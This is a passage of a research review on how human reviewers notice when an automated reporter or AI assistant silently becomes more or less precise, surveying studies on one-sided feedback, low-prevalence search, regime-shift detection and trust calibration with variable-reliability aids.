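Reviewers could do without checks if they could tell from the content of reports that the reporter had got better or worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people find this difficult. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the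 figures were 38% for the accurate assistant and 48% for the inaccurate one. These results show that people need outcomes to judge a reporter, but because each assistant's track record was set in advance, they don't show how people respond when a familiar reporter changes.

Reviewers usually find out when they have wrongly accepted a report, but often don't when they have wrongly dismissed one. Evidence that a reporter is reliable is therefore harder to get than evidence that it is unreliable, and it becomes scarcer as the reviewer's trust falls.

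For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, a fall in precision from 80% to 20% and a rise from 20% to 80% would each take about 4 reports to notice if every report were checked. If the reviewer learns the truth only about reports they accept, and still uses the best threshold for the old precision, the same approximation gives about 7 arriving reports for the fall and more than 30 for the rise.

In both cases the reviewer accepts about half of the reports after the change. After the fall, most of the accepted reports are false, which surprises the reviewer. After the rise, nearly all of them are true, but 77% of accepted reports were already true before it because the strict threshold kept out most of the false ones. An attentive reviewer could detect the rise sooner by noticing that they accept three times as many reports as before, but a reviewer who dismisses every report unread would not see that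 increase.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of trap the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they correct first impressions that were too positive but get few chances to correct those that were too negative.

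The bias can occur even if nobody avoids a reporter completely. Suppose several reviewers try a new checker with a precision of 50%, and each reads two reports. Those who find both false read only one more, and everyone else reads ten more. On average, the reviewers who started with two false reports estimate the precision at 17%, and those who started with two true ones at 58%. The average over all reviewers is 44%, although each estimate is the share of true reports that reviewer saw.

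*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that averages are biased downwards whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. The bias fades as observations accumulate. Ideal Bayesian reasoners would be right on average, but in the standard case with bell-shaped distributions, most would still be too pessimistic.

Denrell's proofs assume that the option's quality is constant. When a tool improves unannounced, the reviewer may have been right to stop reading its reports, because the tool was bad at the time, but that evidence is now out of date. False alarms about a decline are dangerous because they too can stop the reviewer from seeing new evidence. If the programmer in the earlier example stops reading the tool's reports after a run of bad luck, they will not learn that its precision is still 80%. But a false alarm about an improvement leads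 them to accept more reports, and the false ones among these soon show the mistake.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes people more likely to stay with options that really are poor. Similarly, a reviewer who waits for more evidence before dismissing a reporter is less likely to dismiss a good one, but will accept more false reports from bad ones.

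### One-sided feedback about people

In the best-known experiment on this kind of feedback, *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, each of the 120 participants had €7.50 to keep or hand over. If they handed it over, the pot could grow to €30, which the other person could share or keep.

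Participants expected 52% of the people in the videos to share the money, but 80% did. Some participants learned every person's decision, others learned only the decisions of people they had trusted with money, and a third group learned none. PsyBlog reports that estimates rose to 71% in the group with full feedback. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues write in a later chapter, *Trust as a personal resource*, that the bias "vanished" in this group. The original abstract says only that cynicism was reduced, which fits the 71% better. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too sceptical.

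One-sided feedback helped surprisingly little, even though participants who received it must have seen that many of the people they trusted did share. They may have credited themselves for choosing well. A reviewer with a strict threshold could likewise take a run of good accepted reports as proof of their own judgement rather than the tool's. The experiment supports the idea that one-sided feedback preserves distrust, but it doesn't show that people miss an improvement after a decline, because the distrust was there from the start and the share of trustworthy people was constant.

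Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes researchers' argument that people often learn whether a machine's recommendation was right only if they act on it. Apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore come partly from a lack of evidence about their accuracy.

### When missed truths come back

One objection is that distrust can correct itself, because the problem may resurface after a reviewer dismisses a true report. A second researcher may report the same flaw, an attacker may exploit it, or the original sender may appeal. In a hospital, a patient whose alert a nurse dismissed may become visibly ill within hours.

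A team that dismisses every report unread can still notice a rise in precision when true reports resurface, but how well this works depends on how many resurface and how soon. Suppose precision rises from 40% to 80%, and one in ten of the true reports resurfaces immediately. Even if the team knows that one in ten usually resurfaces, it needs about 184 arriving reports to notice the improvement, which takes more than a year at three a week. Checking a random one in ten of the arriving reports takes half as many arrivals. Random checks also identify false reports, while a dismissed report that never resurfaces may be false or may describe a real flaw that nobody has found again. This is one argument for auditing a sample of dismissed reports.

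The three routes also differ in quality. Duplicates mostly reveal flaws that are easy to find, so they provide little evidence about a reporter that has become good at finding obscure ones. Incidents provide convincing evidence, but only after harm has occurred. Appeals are quick, but senders of false reports can appeal too, so each appeal needs checking. Automated checkers don't appeal when a programmer dismisses their alerts.

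The objection is therefore correct that distrust need not last forever, which is consistent with Denrell's finding that the bias fades as observations accumulate. But for rare, slow-moving problems such as hidden security flaws, distrust may outlast the new level of precision.

Accepted false reports can stay hidden as well. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a false sepsis alert may see the patient recover and count the alert as correct. A programmer may add a harmless safety check to code that was never at risk. When acting on a report hides whether it was true, reviewers can keep trusting a reporter long after its precision has fallen.

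## Laboratory studies of people adjusting to a changed share of true cases

Psychologists have tested how people's judgements respond to the share of true cases, usually with simple tasks and no automated aid. Participants view a series of items, such as X-rays of bags, and decide whether each contains a target. Each item is like a report that a reviewer must accept or reject, so the share of items with a target, which psychologists call prevalence, corresponds to precision. Many of these experiments compare people at two constant levels of prevalence. A few change prevalence partway through without telling participants when, which is closer to what a reviewer faces after an unannounced update to the tool.

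### Thresholds that move too little

When targets become rarer or more common, people who can learn the odds usually adjust their acceptance threshold too little. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the β in the formula for the best threshold.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* analysed data from 197 to 229 people in each of five conditions. In some conditions people had reason to expect one answer more than the other, and in others one answer earned a larger reward. In all five, people moved their thresholds, but not far enough to reach the most profitable position.

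*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes several possible explanations. People may misjudge how common targets are, how much each mistake costs, or how closely other items resemble targets. They may also place the threshold between the weakest and strongest evidence they expect. Someone who did only this would keep the same threshold when targets became rarer, because the weakest and strongest evidence would not have changed.

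According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often underuse base rates given in a written summary but respond better to base rates they learn from experience.

A reviewer who adjusts too little ("sluggish beta") will accept too many false reports after precision falls and reject too many true ones after it rises. The harm may be modest, because in the earlier example half the ideal adjustment brought most of the possible improvement.

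### Rare targets in visual search

Some of the most important searches are for targets that are rarely present. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target in half the images.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. Misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence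 on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) attributes this mainly to a stricter threshold for reporting a target.

By the formula, much of the rise in misses is the right response to the odds, although psychologists, who call it the low-prevalence effect, usually treat it as a failure. A searcher with a d′ of 3 and a threshold at the midpoint misses 7% of targets, as people did in the 2005 experiment when half the images had one. If only 1% of images have a target and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.53 standard deviations above the midpoint, and this searcher should miss 51%. The searchers' miss rate of 30% corresponds to a threshold 0.98 above the midpoint, a little under two thirds of the way to the best one. They were therefore too lenient to minimise total errors. Airport screeners should be more lenient still, because missing a gun is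 much worse than opening a harmless bag.

Even that estimate may be too high, because it assumes that a stricter threshold caused all the extra misses. People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that this may explain small losses of sensitivity in some of their tests. Similarly, when a reporter becomes less precise, its reviewer might not only become stricter but also stop reading each report sooner, and so become worse at telling true reports from false ones.

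The shift in threshold is common across many kinds of search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. These standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, so the figure can't be compared with the best shift from the formula. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be lower.

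Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of getting people to miss fewer rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people searched through long stretches with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with common targets and feedback on every answer. False alarms rose too, so the bursts seem to have made people more willing to report a target, not better at recognising one.

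Caruso and colleagues think that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were overall. If so, a reviewer who learns the truth only about an unrepresentative batch of reports will adopt a threshold that suits that batch. For instance, a programmer who hears back only about the most convincing alerts may become too lenient with the rest. The results with bursts also suggest that reviewers could loosen a strict threshold after a reporter improves, if they get feedback on enough true reports.

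### Changes without feedback

Without feedback on their answers, people can move their thresholds in the wrong direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue and got no feedback. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range at first, but the share fell to 6% between the 200th dot and the 351st. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while a group whose share stayed at 50% did not.

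Students counted more dots as blue when blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers told them to expect the change or cut the share from 50% to 6% in a single step. Asking students to be consistent didn't reduce the effect. Adding a $10 prize for the five most consistent students reduced it but did not eliminate it. When blue dots instead became more common, rising from 6% to 50%, students became stricter about what counted as blue. Levari and colleagues also found that standards widened when threatening faces became rarer, and when students acting as an ethics board saw fewer unethical research proposals.

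For a reviewer, this would mean adjusting in the wrong direction. As a reporter got worse, the reviewer would start accepting borderline reports that they used to dismiss. The confirmed rate would fall less than precision did, which would partly hide the decline. In the earlier example, the reviewer made 31 errors per 100 reports by not adjusting when precision fell from 80% to 20%. If they became more lenient by 0.3 standard deviations, they would make 40. If the reporter improved, the reviewer would start dismissing reports that they used to accept.

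Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback explains why these results differ from those in visual search. They repeated the dot task online with 60 people and analysed data from 51. In each of two rounds, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then the share dropped to 10% for the next 400 without any signal. After the drop, people became stricter in the round with feedback after every dot and more lenient in the round without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either round. This is one of the closest laboratory equivalents to an unannounced fall in precision, although people were told that some series might have many blue dots and others few.

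Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can observe about their own judgments. People without feedback may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback can see that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they tighten their standard.

The order of the rounds mattered too. People who had the round with feedback first had a strict threshold by its end, when 10% of the dots were blue. They stayed strict in the next round, which had no feedback, although it began with 50% blue dots again. A second experiment, with rounded and spiky shapes, had the same result. *How one block of trials influences the next* also reports persistent effects of prevalence and feedback, in judgements about skin lesions. A reviewer who has learned from experience that a reporter is poor may similarly stay strict after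 the reporter improves, if nobody tells them which dismissed reports were true.

Without feedback, how far people's standards widen probably depends on how clearly they know what they are looking for. Levari and colleagues say there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a face is threatening. The same may be true of whether a post is abusive, but a code flaw either exists or doesn't. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts distinguished cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they got feedback, and that neither shifted significantly without it. A study of road hazards also found no clear loosening. A reviewer of code warnings who never learns the outcomes may therefore be more likely to keep the same threshold than to move it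 the wrong way.

### Judging whether the odds have changed

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked people directly whether a change had happened, whereas researchers in the experiments described so far inferred people's beliefs about the odds from their answers. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch, but not whether or when the switch had happened. The two urns would correspond to the reporter's old and new precision, and each ball to a report the reviewer has checked.

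How much a blue ball should change someone's mind depends on the known proportions of the urns and the known chance of a switch. Suppose one urn is 60% red, the other is 40% red, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2.5%. If the first three balls are all blue, the probability that the computer has switched is only 16%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, a single blue ball raises the probability to 69%.

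Massey and Wu found that people responded too similarly in the two situations. People focused on the colours of the balls and paid too little attention to the process that produced them, which Massey and Wu call "system neglect". In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, and the best strategy was to predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. When the urns were similar and switches were rare, students first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was 11% on average. When the urns were very different and switches were frequent, they waited until it was 90%.

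The same tendency therefore produced overreaction in the first situation and underreaction in the second. The correct probabilities already accounted for how rare switches were, so that rarity does not justify the underreaction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a similar pattern in its title.

If reviewers behave like Massey and Wu's participants, they will be slow to accept that precision has collapsed from 90% to 10% in a tool that changes often. They will also take a few false reports as proof that precision has slipped from 60% to 40% in a tool that rarely changes. The same applies to improvements, since the colours in the experiment are arbitrary. Overreaction may be a particular risk with low-precision tools, because a long run of false reports looks alarming but is only weak evidence of a decline. This last prediction goes beyond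 Massey and Wu's data, as they tested only pairs of urns that were mirror images of each other.

People's stated beliefs may also change less than their behaviour. In another of the experiments, 40 students estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. When the urns differed most and switches were most frequent, a blue ball should have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by 12. When the urns were most similar and switches were rarest, it should have raised them by 6 points, but it raised them by 2. The students underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of urns and switching rates. The students who predicted colours, by contrast, changed their predictions 42% more often than the best strategy required. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a number gradually from their last answer, whereas a choice between two colours doesn't allow gradual change.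 A reviewer might likewise report only a small loss of trust in a tool while already dismissing most of its warnings.

Practice helped only a little. The students who gave probabilities learned the outcome after each series of ten balls, but nearly all their improvement came in the first quarter of the session.

### Differences from a reviewer's work

Participants in these experiments get a lot of evidence quickly. Lyu and colleagues showed people 400 dots after the drop in prevalence, each for half a second. A project that receives three reports a week would take more than two and a half years to receive that many, and by then reviewers would have forgotten much of what they learned from the early ones.

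The experimenters also know the truth about every item and can reveal it immediately. Reviewers often get only delayed or partial feedback, and Lyu and colleagues note that its effects on the threshold still need testing. Periodic summaries may not be an adequate substitute for feedback on each item. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift in threshold, but they found no reliable effect of feedback after a whole block of images, though the evidence on blocks came from a single publication.

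Participants had little at stake: Massey and Wu paid 9 cents for each correct prediction, and wrong answers in the dot experiments harmed nobody. Higher stakes might make people more careful about rare cases. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. Experience seems to offer limited protection, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

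Finally, these tasks had no reporter for people to trust or distrust. When blue dots became rare, participants had no source to blame or ignore, whereas a programmer who has wasted time on false warnings can switch off the checker.

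## Laboratory studies of automated aids whose reliability changes unannounced

People who learn whether each of an automated aid's recommendations was right usually notice when the aid gets better or worse, but they adjust their estimates of its reliability late and by too little. Without that feedback, their trust may not change at all when the aid's reliability does.

Most of these experiments vary the aid's accuracy, not its precision. The aid usually gives an answer for every item, such as "blue" or "orange", so the share of items it gets right is also the share of its claims that are true. The two shares can differ for a code checker, which leaves most code unreported. Participants also never have to interpret silence from an aid that always answers, so these experiments can't separate compliance from reliance.

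### Gradual changes without feedback

In an experiment that Rittenberg and colleagues published in 2024, 98 people judged whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was always 51% to 49%, and each image stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. Before each image, an automated aid recommended an answer. For 53 of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, one step every 50 images. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%.

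The researchers described the images as soil samples and warned that the aid's accuracy might vary with location. They told participants about each move to a new location, but not whether the accuracy had changed or in which direction. Participants therefore had a hint about when the accuracy might change, which reviewers usually lack. Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

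Every ten images, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they could trust the aid. Trust fell after a delay in the group whose aid got worse. It also fell steadily in the group whose aid improved, and did not recover even during the last 50 images, when the aid made no mistakes.

Participants could judge the aid only by their own impressions, which were poor evidence. Suppose someone gets 70% of the images right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. They will agree with an aid that guesses at random on 50% of images, and with a perfect aid on only 70%. By the approximation in the statistics section, this person would need about 36 images to notice a sudden switch from the random aid to the perfect one, compared with about 4 if they learned the right answers.

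The researchers, from the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, suggest another explanation. People who start with a bad aid may soon stop comparing its recommendations with their own impressions, and so miss the improvement. This would be a version of the hot stove effect, although the aid's recommendations stayed in view throughout.

In a second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid that started at 70% accuracy and reached 100% after 150 images. Their trust rose until the aid reached 100% and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that an aid should be about 70% accurate when people first use it, which earlier research had also suggested was the minimum for an aid to be useful.

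The evidence for 70% as a dividing line is weak. The researchers tested only two starting levels for an improving aid, and they recruited the 70% group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two levels. During the first 50 images, the 70% group trusted its aid less than the other group trusted an aid that was guessing. A better first impression therefore can't explain why trust later rose in one group and fell in the other.

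A minimum of 70% is not sensible for precision either. An aid that chooses between two possible answers and is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, but a code checker with 50% precision may be very useful if real flaws are rare. In the first section's example, a report from a tool with 15% precision still multiplied the odds of a real case by 18.

### Trust and behaviour can come apart

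People's answers followed the aid's accuracy even when their trust didn't. In Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the group with the improving aid got more images right over time, although its trust in the aid was falling. The researchers took this as a sign that people were still using the aid.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who did the same colour task, again without feedback, but answered once before seeing the aid's recommendation and once after. The researchers measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. Trust did not change significantly in either the group whose aid improved or the group whose aid got worse. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 images in the first group and fell by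 about 3 in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. However, the same pattern could appear even if nobody noticed the aid change. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. An aid that guesses also disagrees with many right answers. Suppose someone gets 70% of the images right alone. When the aid disagrees, they switch 40% of the time if their first answer was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong. As the aid goes from guessing to perfect, their dependence will rise from 43% to 50%, although they decide in the same way throughout.

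The improvement in people's final answers is even weaker evidence that they adapted. Anyone who follows an aid at a constant rate will get more answers right when the aid gets better and fewer when it gets worse. A reviewer's decisions may therefore improve after a silent upgrade to a code checker even if the reviewer has learned nothing about it.

A lack of feedback seemed an obvious reason why trust didn't follow accuracy, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy, contrary to what they expected. People who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who had started with one that guessed, and neither group's trust changed significantly over the 300 images.

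Performance again followed the aid's accuracy, most strongly in the group whose aid got worse. Holland and Neyedli suggest that the aid's good start made these participants less critical, so they kept following it as it declined. This is some of the clearest evidence that first impressions last, but it conflicts with other experiments in which people who received feedback changed their estimates.

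### How quickly estimates move

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 240 students in three such experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students sorted ships on a map into six types. After classifying each ship themselves, they saw an aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then estimated the probability that the aid's next recommendation would be correct.

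The aid's accuracy changed without warning:

- In the first experiment, it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships and 75% for the next 80.
- In the second, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting with either level. A third group had an aid that was 75% accurate throughout.
- In the third, it was 90% for 40 ships, dropped to 30%, 50% or 70% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The researchers told these students at the start that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past.

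On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The estimates also depended more heavily on whether the latest recommendation had been right than the sequence justified. Each set of eight or ten ships had a fixed number of correct recommendations, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right, although the students didn't know this.

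Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how the students might have been learning. One of the simplest is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. A single error lowers an estimate of 75% to 73% when α is 0.03 and to 49% when α is 0.35.

The best model in seven of the eight groups combined a slow learner and a fast one. It assumes that people keep two running estimates and normally report the slow one. If the two differ by more than a certain amount, people take this as a sign that something has changed and report the fast one instead. For students whose aid started at 90% in the first experiment, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 31 percentage points. Someone with these values whose two estimates both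 started at 75% would respond to three recommendations like this:

| Recommendation | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 73% | 49% | 73% |
| Wrong | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Right | 71% | 56% | 71% |

Two errors in a row make the reported estimate fall sharply, and a single success restores it. Yet an aid with a steady accuracy of 75% will get both recommendations wrong in one pair out of 16. The slow estimate needs about 23 recommendations to move halfway to a new level. A reviewer who learned this way would overreact to short runs of false reports and still be slow to adjust to a lasting change. The values are averages over many students, so few individuals will have behaved exactly like this.

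A model in which people weigh all their past experience equally did badly. Under this model, someone who saw 100 recommendations at 90% accuracy and then 40 at 30% would still put the aid's accuracy at 73%. The students forgot the past faster than the model predicted, which is sensible if an aid's accuracy may change.

The students also differed a lot from one another. One model assumes that people keep their estimate until the evidence shows it is wrong, then jump to a new one. It best described up to 37% of the students in a group, counting only those for whom one model was clearly best. A model with no learning best described up to 47%. The 47% came from the group whose aid dropped only from 90% to 70% before recovering. Strickland and colleagues point out that some students may not have been trying to learn.

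### Losing trust and regaining it

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the second and third of the ship experiments. Students who had experienced low accuracy gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability when its accuracy was high again. They were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it more reliable than their own classification, but low accuracy made their estimates and acceptance rates diverge. After a reporter's precision falls, what reviewers say about it may therefore be a worse guide to how they treat its reports.

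Researchers often explain such lasting effects by saying people lose trust faster than they gain it. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* lists this "negativity bias" as one of three main properties of how trust develops. The other two are that trust at any moment depends strongly on trust the moment before, and that trust stabilizes with repeated use of the same system.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, compared how much an aid's errors and successes change trust. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. Each participant's aid kept the same accuracy throughout. On a scale from 0 to 100, a correct recommendation raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right. A wrong recommendation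 lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

Reacting more strongly to errors than to successes doesn't necessarily show a bias. Under the delta rule, someone who estimates an aid's accuracy at 75% will lower that estimate three times as much after an error as they would raise it after a success, because the error is more surprising. Average trust at the end of the experiment was 57 to 82 points, depending on the aid's accuracy, so even an unbiased learner would have reacted more strongly to errors. This comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't a probability. A fairer test of bias would compare errors by a trusted aid with successes by an equally distrusted one.

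In a clearer departure from good reasoning, people lost more trust in the aid when the same error had worse consequences. When they had first chosen the right picture, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one, although the aid had performed equally badly in both cases. A programmer who spends a day on a false alert may likewise lose more trust in the checker than a colleague who spots the mistake at once.

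In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants operated a robot whose autonomous functions became less reliable at different points in different runs. These drops affected participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy. But trust was more strongly related to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance.

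### Judgments before the evidence is in

People may lose trust faster than they regain it, even if they notice a decline no sooner than an improvement. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality as it sorted objects into two bins, getting 25%, 50% or 75% right. The students pressed a button when they felt they knew the robot's accuracy, which at that moment rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed another button when they noticed a change, and again when they were confident about the new level. The time they took to notice did not differ significantly between rises and falls.

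Students were confident after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition, but their answers were often wrong. They correctly said whether accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same in 67% of trials with a change of 50 percentage points and 48% with a change of 25 points. When accuracy hadn't changed, they were right in 36% of trials and reported a change in the rest. Guessing would give 33% correct answers.

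By the approximation in the statistics section, five or six objects are enough to notice a change of 50 points, but a change of 25 points takes more than 20 objects. The students waited about equally long in both cases. Those who watched longer tended to be right more often.

Furuya and colleagues calculate that reporting a rise whenever the robot gets at least four of six objects right would detect an increase in accuracy from 50% to 75% in 83% of cases. The students detected it in 50%. The comparison is unfair to the students, because the same rule would also report a rise in 34% of cases when the robot's accuracy had stayed at 50%.

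The experiment probably encouraged hasty answers, because the students knew exactly when a change might happen and one did happen in two thirds of the main trials. Reviewers with no particular reason to expect a change may wait longer or not look for one at all.

### Beliefs about AI assistants

People's experience with an AI assistant on one kind of work affects what they expect of it on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items of each. For each item, they could answer themselves or let an AI assistant do it, and they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items.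 The results therefore concern beliefs about a simulated assistant, not about any particular model.

The AI's accuracy changed only when the task visibly changed, so people had good reason to start afresh, but they did so only in part. Each additional 10 percentage points in a person's final estimate of its accuracy on one task went with an additional 3 to 4 points in their first estimate on the next. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, although Biswas and colleagues regard what they found as irrational. If reviewers carry over their estimates in the same way when a checker files several kinds of warning, a decline in the precision of one kind could lead them to trust the other kinds less.

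Within each task, people changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule required. To set that benchmark, the researchers first asked everyone how one right or wrong answer from the AI would change their estimate. Someone who expects to change their mind a lot must have a weak initial opinion, so Bayes' rule requires larger changes from them.

The same researchers later found that this average combined two different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that 67% of estimates didn't change at all after feedback, while the rest moved by about 95% of the amount Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure may overstate how well people updated, because it excludes every case where they should have changed their estimate but didn't.

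People may learn something without changing their estimate, since someone whose belief moves from 70% to 72% may not bother to adjust the slider. Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising, which fits this explanation. But people who never changed an estimate in all 30 items were off by an average of 30 percentage points at the end of each task, compared with 21 for everyone else. A manager who surveys reviewers soon after a change may therefore hear mostly the old opinions, whether or not the reviewers have begun to doubt them.

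These estimates helped to predict behaviour. People were more likely to hand an item to the AI when they thought it more accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability. The gap between trust and behaviour in the colour experiments is therefore not universal.

### Why the results disagree

Feedback alone can't explain why trust follows accuracy in some experiments and not in others. *User Trust Dynamics*, by Yu, Conway and colleagues, contrasts with the colour experiments. Its 21 participants decided whether to pass or examine drinking glasses, using only a warning light from an automated monitor, and then saw whether each glass was faulty. They used four monitors for 30 glasses each, first a perfect one and then, in random order, monitors that were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Trust settled within about 26 glasses, and average trust at the end closely matched the monitors'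 accuracy.

| Experiment | Feedback on each item | Change in accuracy | Stated trust or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | No | 50% to 100%, or the reverse, in 10-point steps | Fell in both groups |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | No | 70% to 100% in 10-point steps | Rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | No | 50% to 100%, or the reverse, in 10-point steps | No significant change |
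| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | 50% to 100%, or the reverse, in 10-point steps | No significant change, but higher after a good start |
| Ship experiments in Strickland and colleagues | Yes | Sudden changes of 15 to 60 points | Followed accuracy late and incompletely |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | A new monitor every 30 glasses | Matched accuracy |

Yu and colleagues told participants that they were using a different monitor each time, so participants had no reason to apply their opinion of one monitor to the next. Their initial trust in the three imperfect monitors was similar. They couldn't see the glass before deciding, so they had no evidence of their own to weigh against the light. In the colour task with feedback, people used what seemed to be the same aid throughout and could credit themselves with many of the right answers.

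The size of each step also matters. Even with feedback, a perfectly attentive person would need about 150 images to notice a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, and each step in the colour experiments lasted only 50 images. A sudden fall from 90% to 30%, as in one of the ship experiments, takes about three recommendations to notice. But small steps can't be the whole explanation, because by the end of the colour experiment with feedback, one group had seen a formerly useless aid give 50 right answers in a row, and the group's trust had still not risen significantly.

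Part of the disagreement may come from the questions researchers asked. Participants in the ship experiments estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be right, which has a definite correct answer. Participants in the colour experiments were asked whether they could trust the aid, and people may answer that partly from a general attitude to machines. Yet Yu and colleagues also asked about trust, on a seven-point scale, and got ratings that matched accuracy. A vague question may make a change harder to detect, but it doesn't prevent people from reporting it.

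How long first impressions seem to last also depends on how trust is measured. With the slow learning rate of 0.03 from the ship experiments, only 9% of an initial difference between two people's estimates would remain after 80 recommendations. But in the colour task with feedback, the difference in trust between the two groups lasted for all 300 images. First impressions may persist in people's general attitude to an aid after their estimates of its accuracy have largely adjusted. This is a guess, because no experiment here measured both in the same people through an unannounced change.

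Trust that matches a monitor's accuracy may not match its precision. The 80% accurate monitor averaged three false alarms and three misses in 30 glasses, so its precision would have been 80% if 15 of the glasses were faulty, but 50% if six were.

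## Alarm research: responses to false alarms in hospitals, cockpits and weather warnings

People who have heard many false alarms often respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. The size of this effect depends largely on whether they can check an alarm themselves and how much other work they have. These studies come closer to a reviewer's situation than those in the previous section, because alarm systems report only suspected problems, while the aids in that section answered every item. However, most of them compare constant levels of precision. The main exceptions are studies of a surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 and of a hospital's removal of irrelevant drug alerts.

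### Two kinds of alarm fatigue

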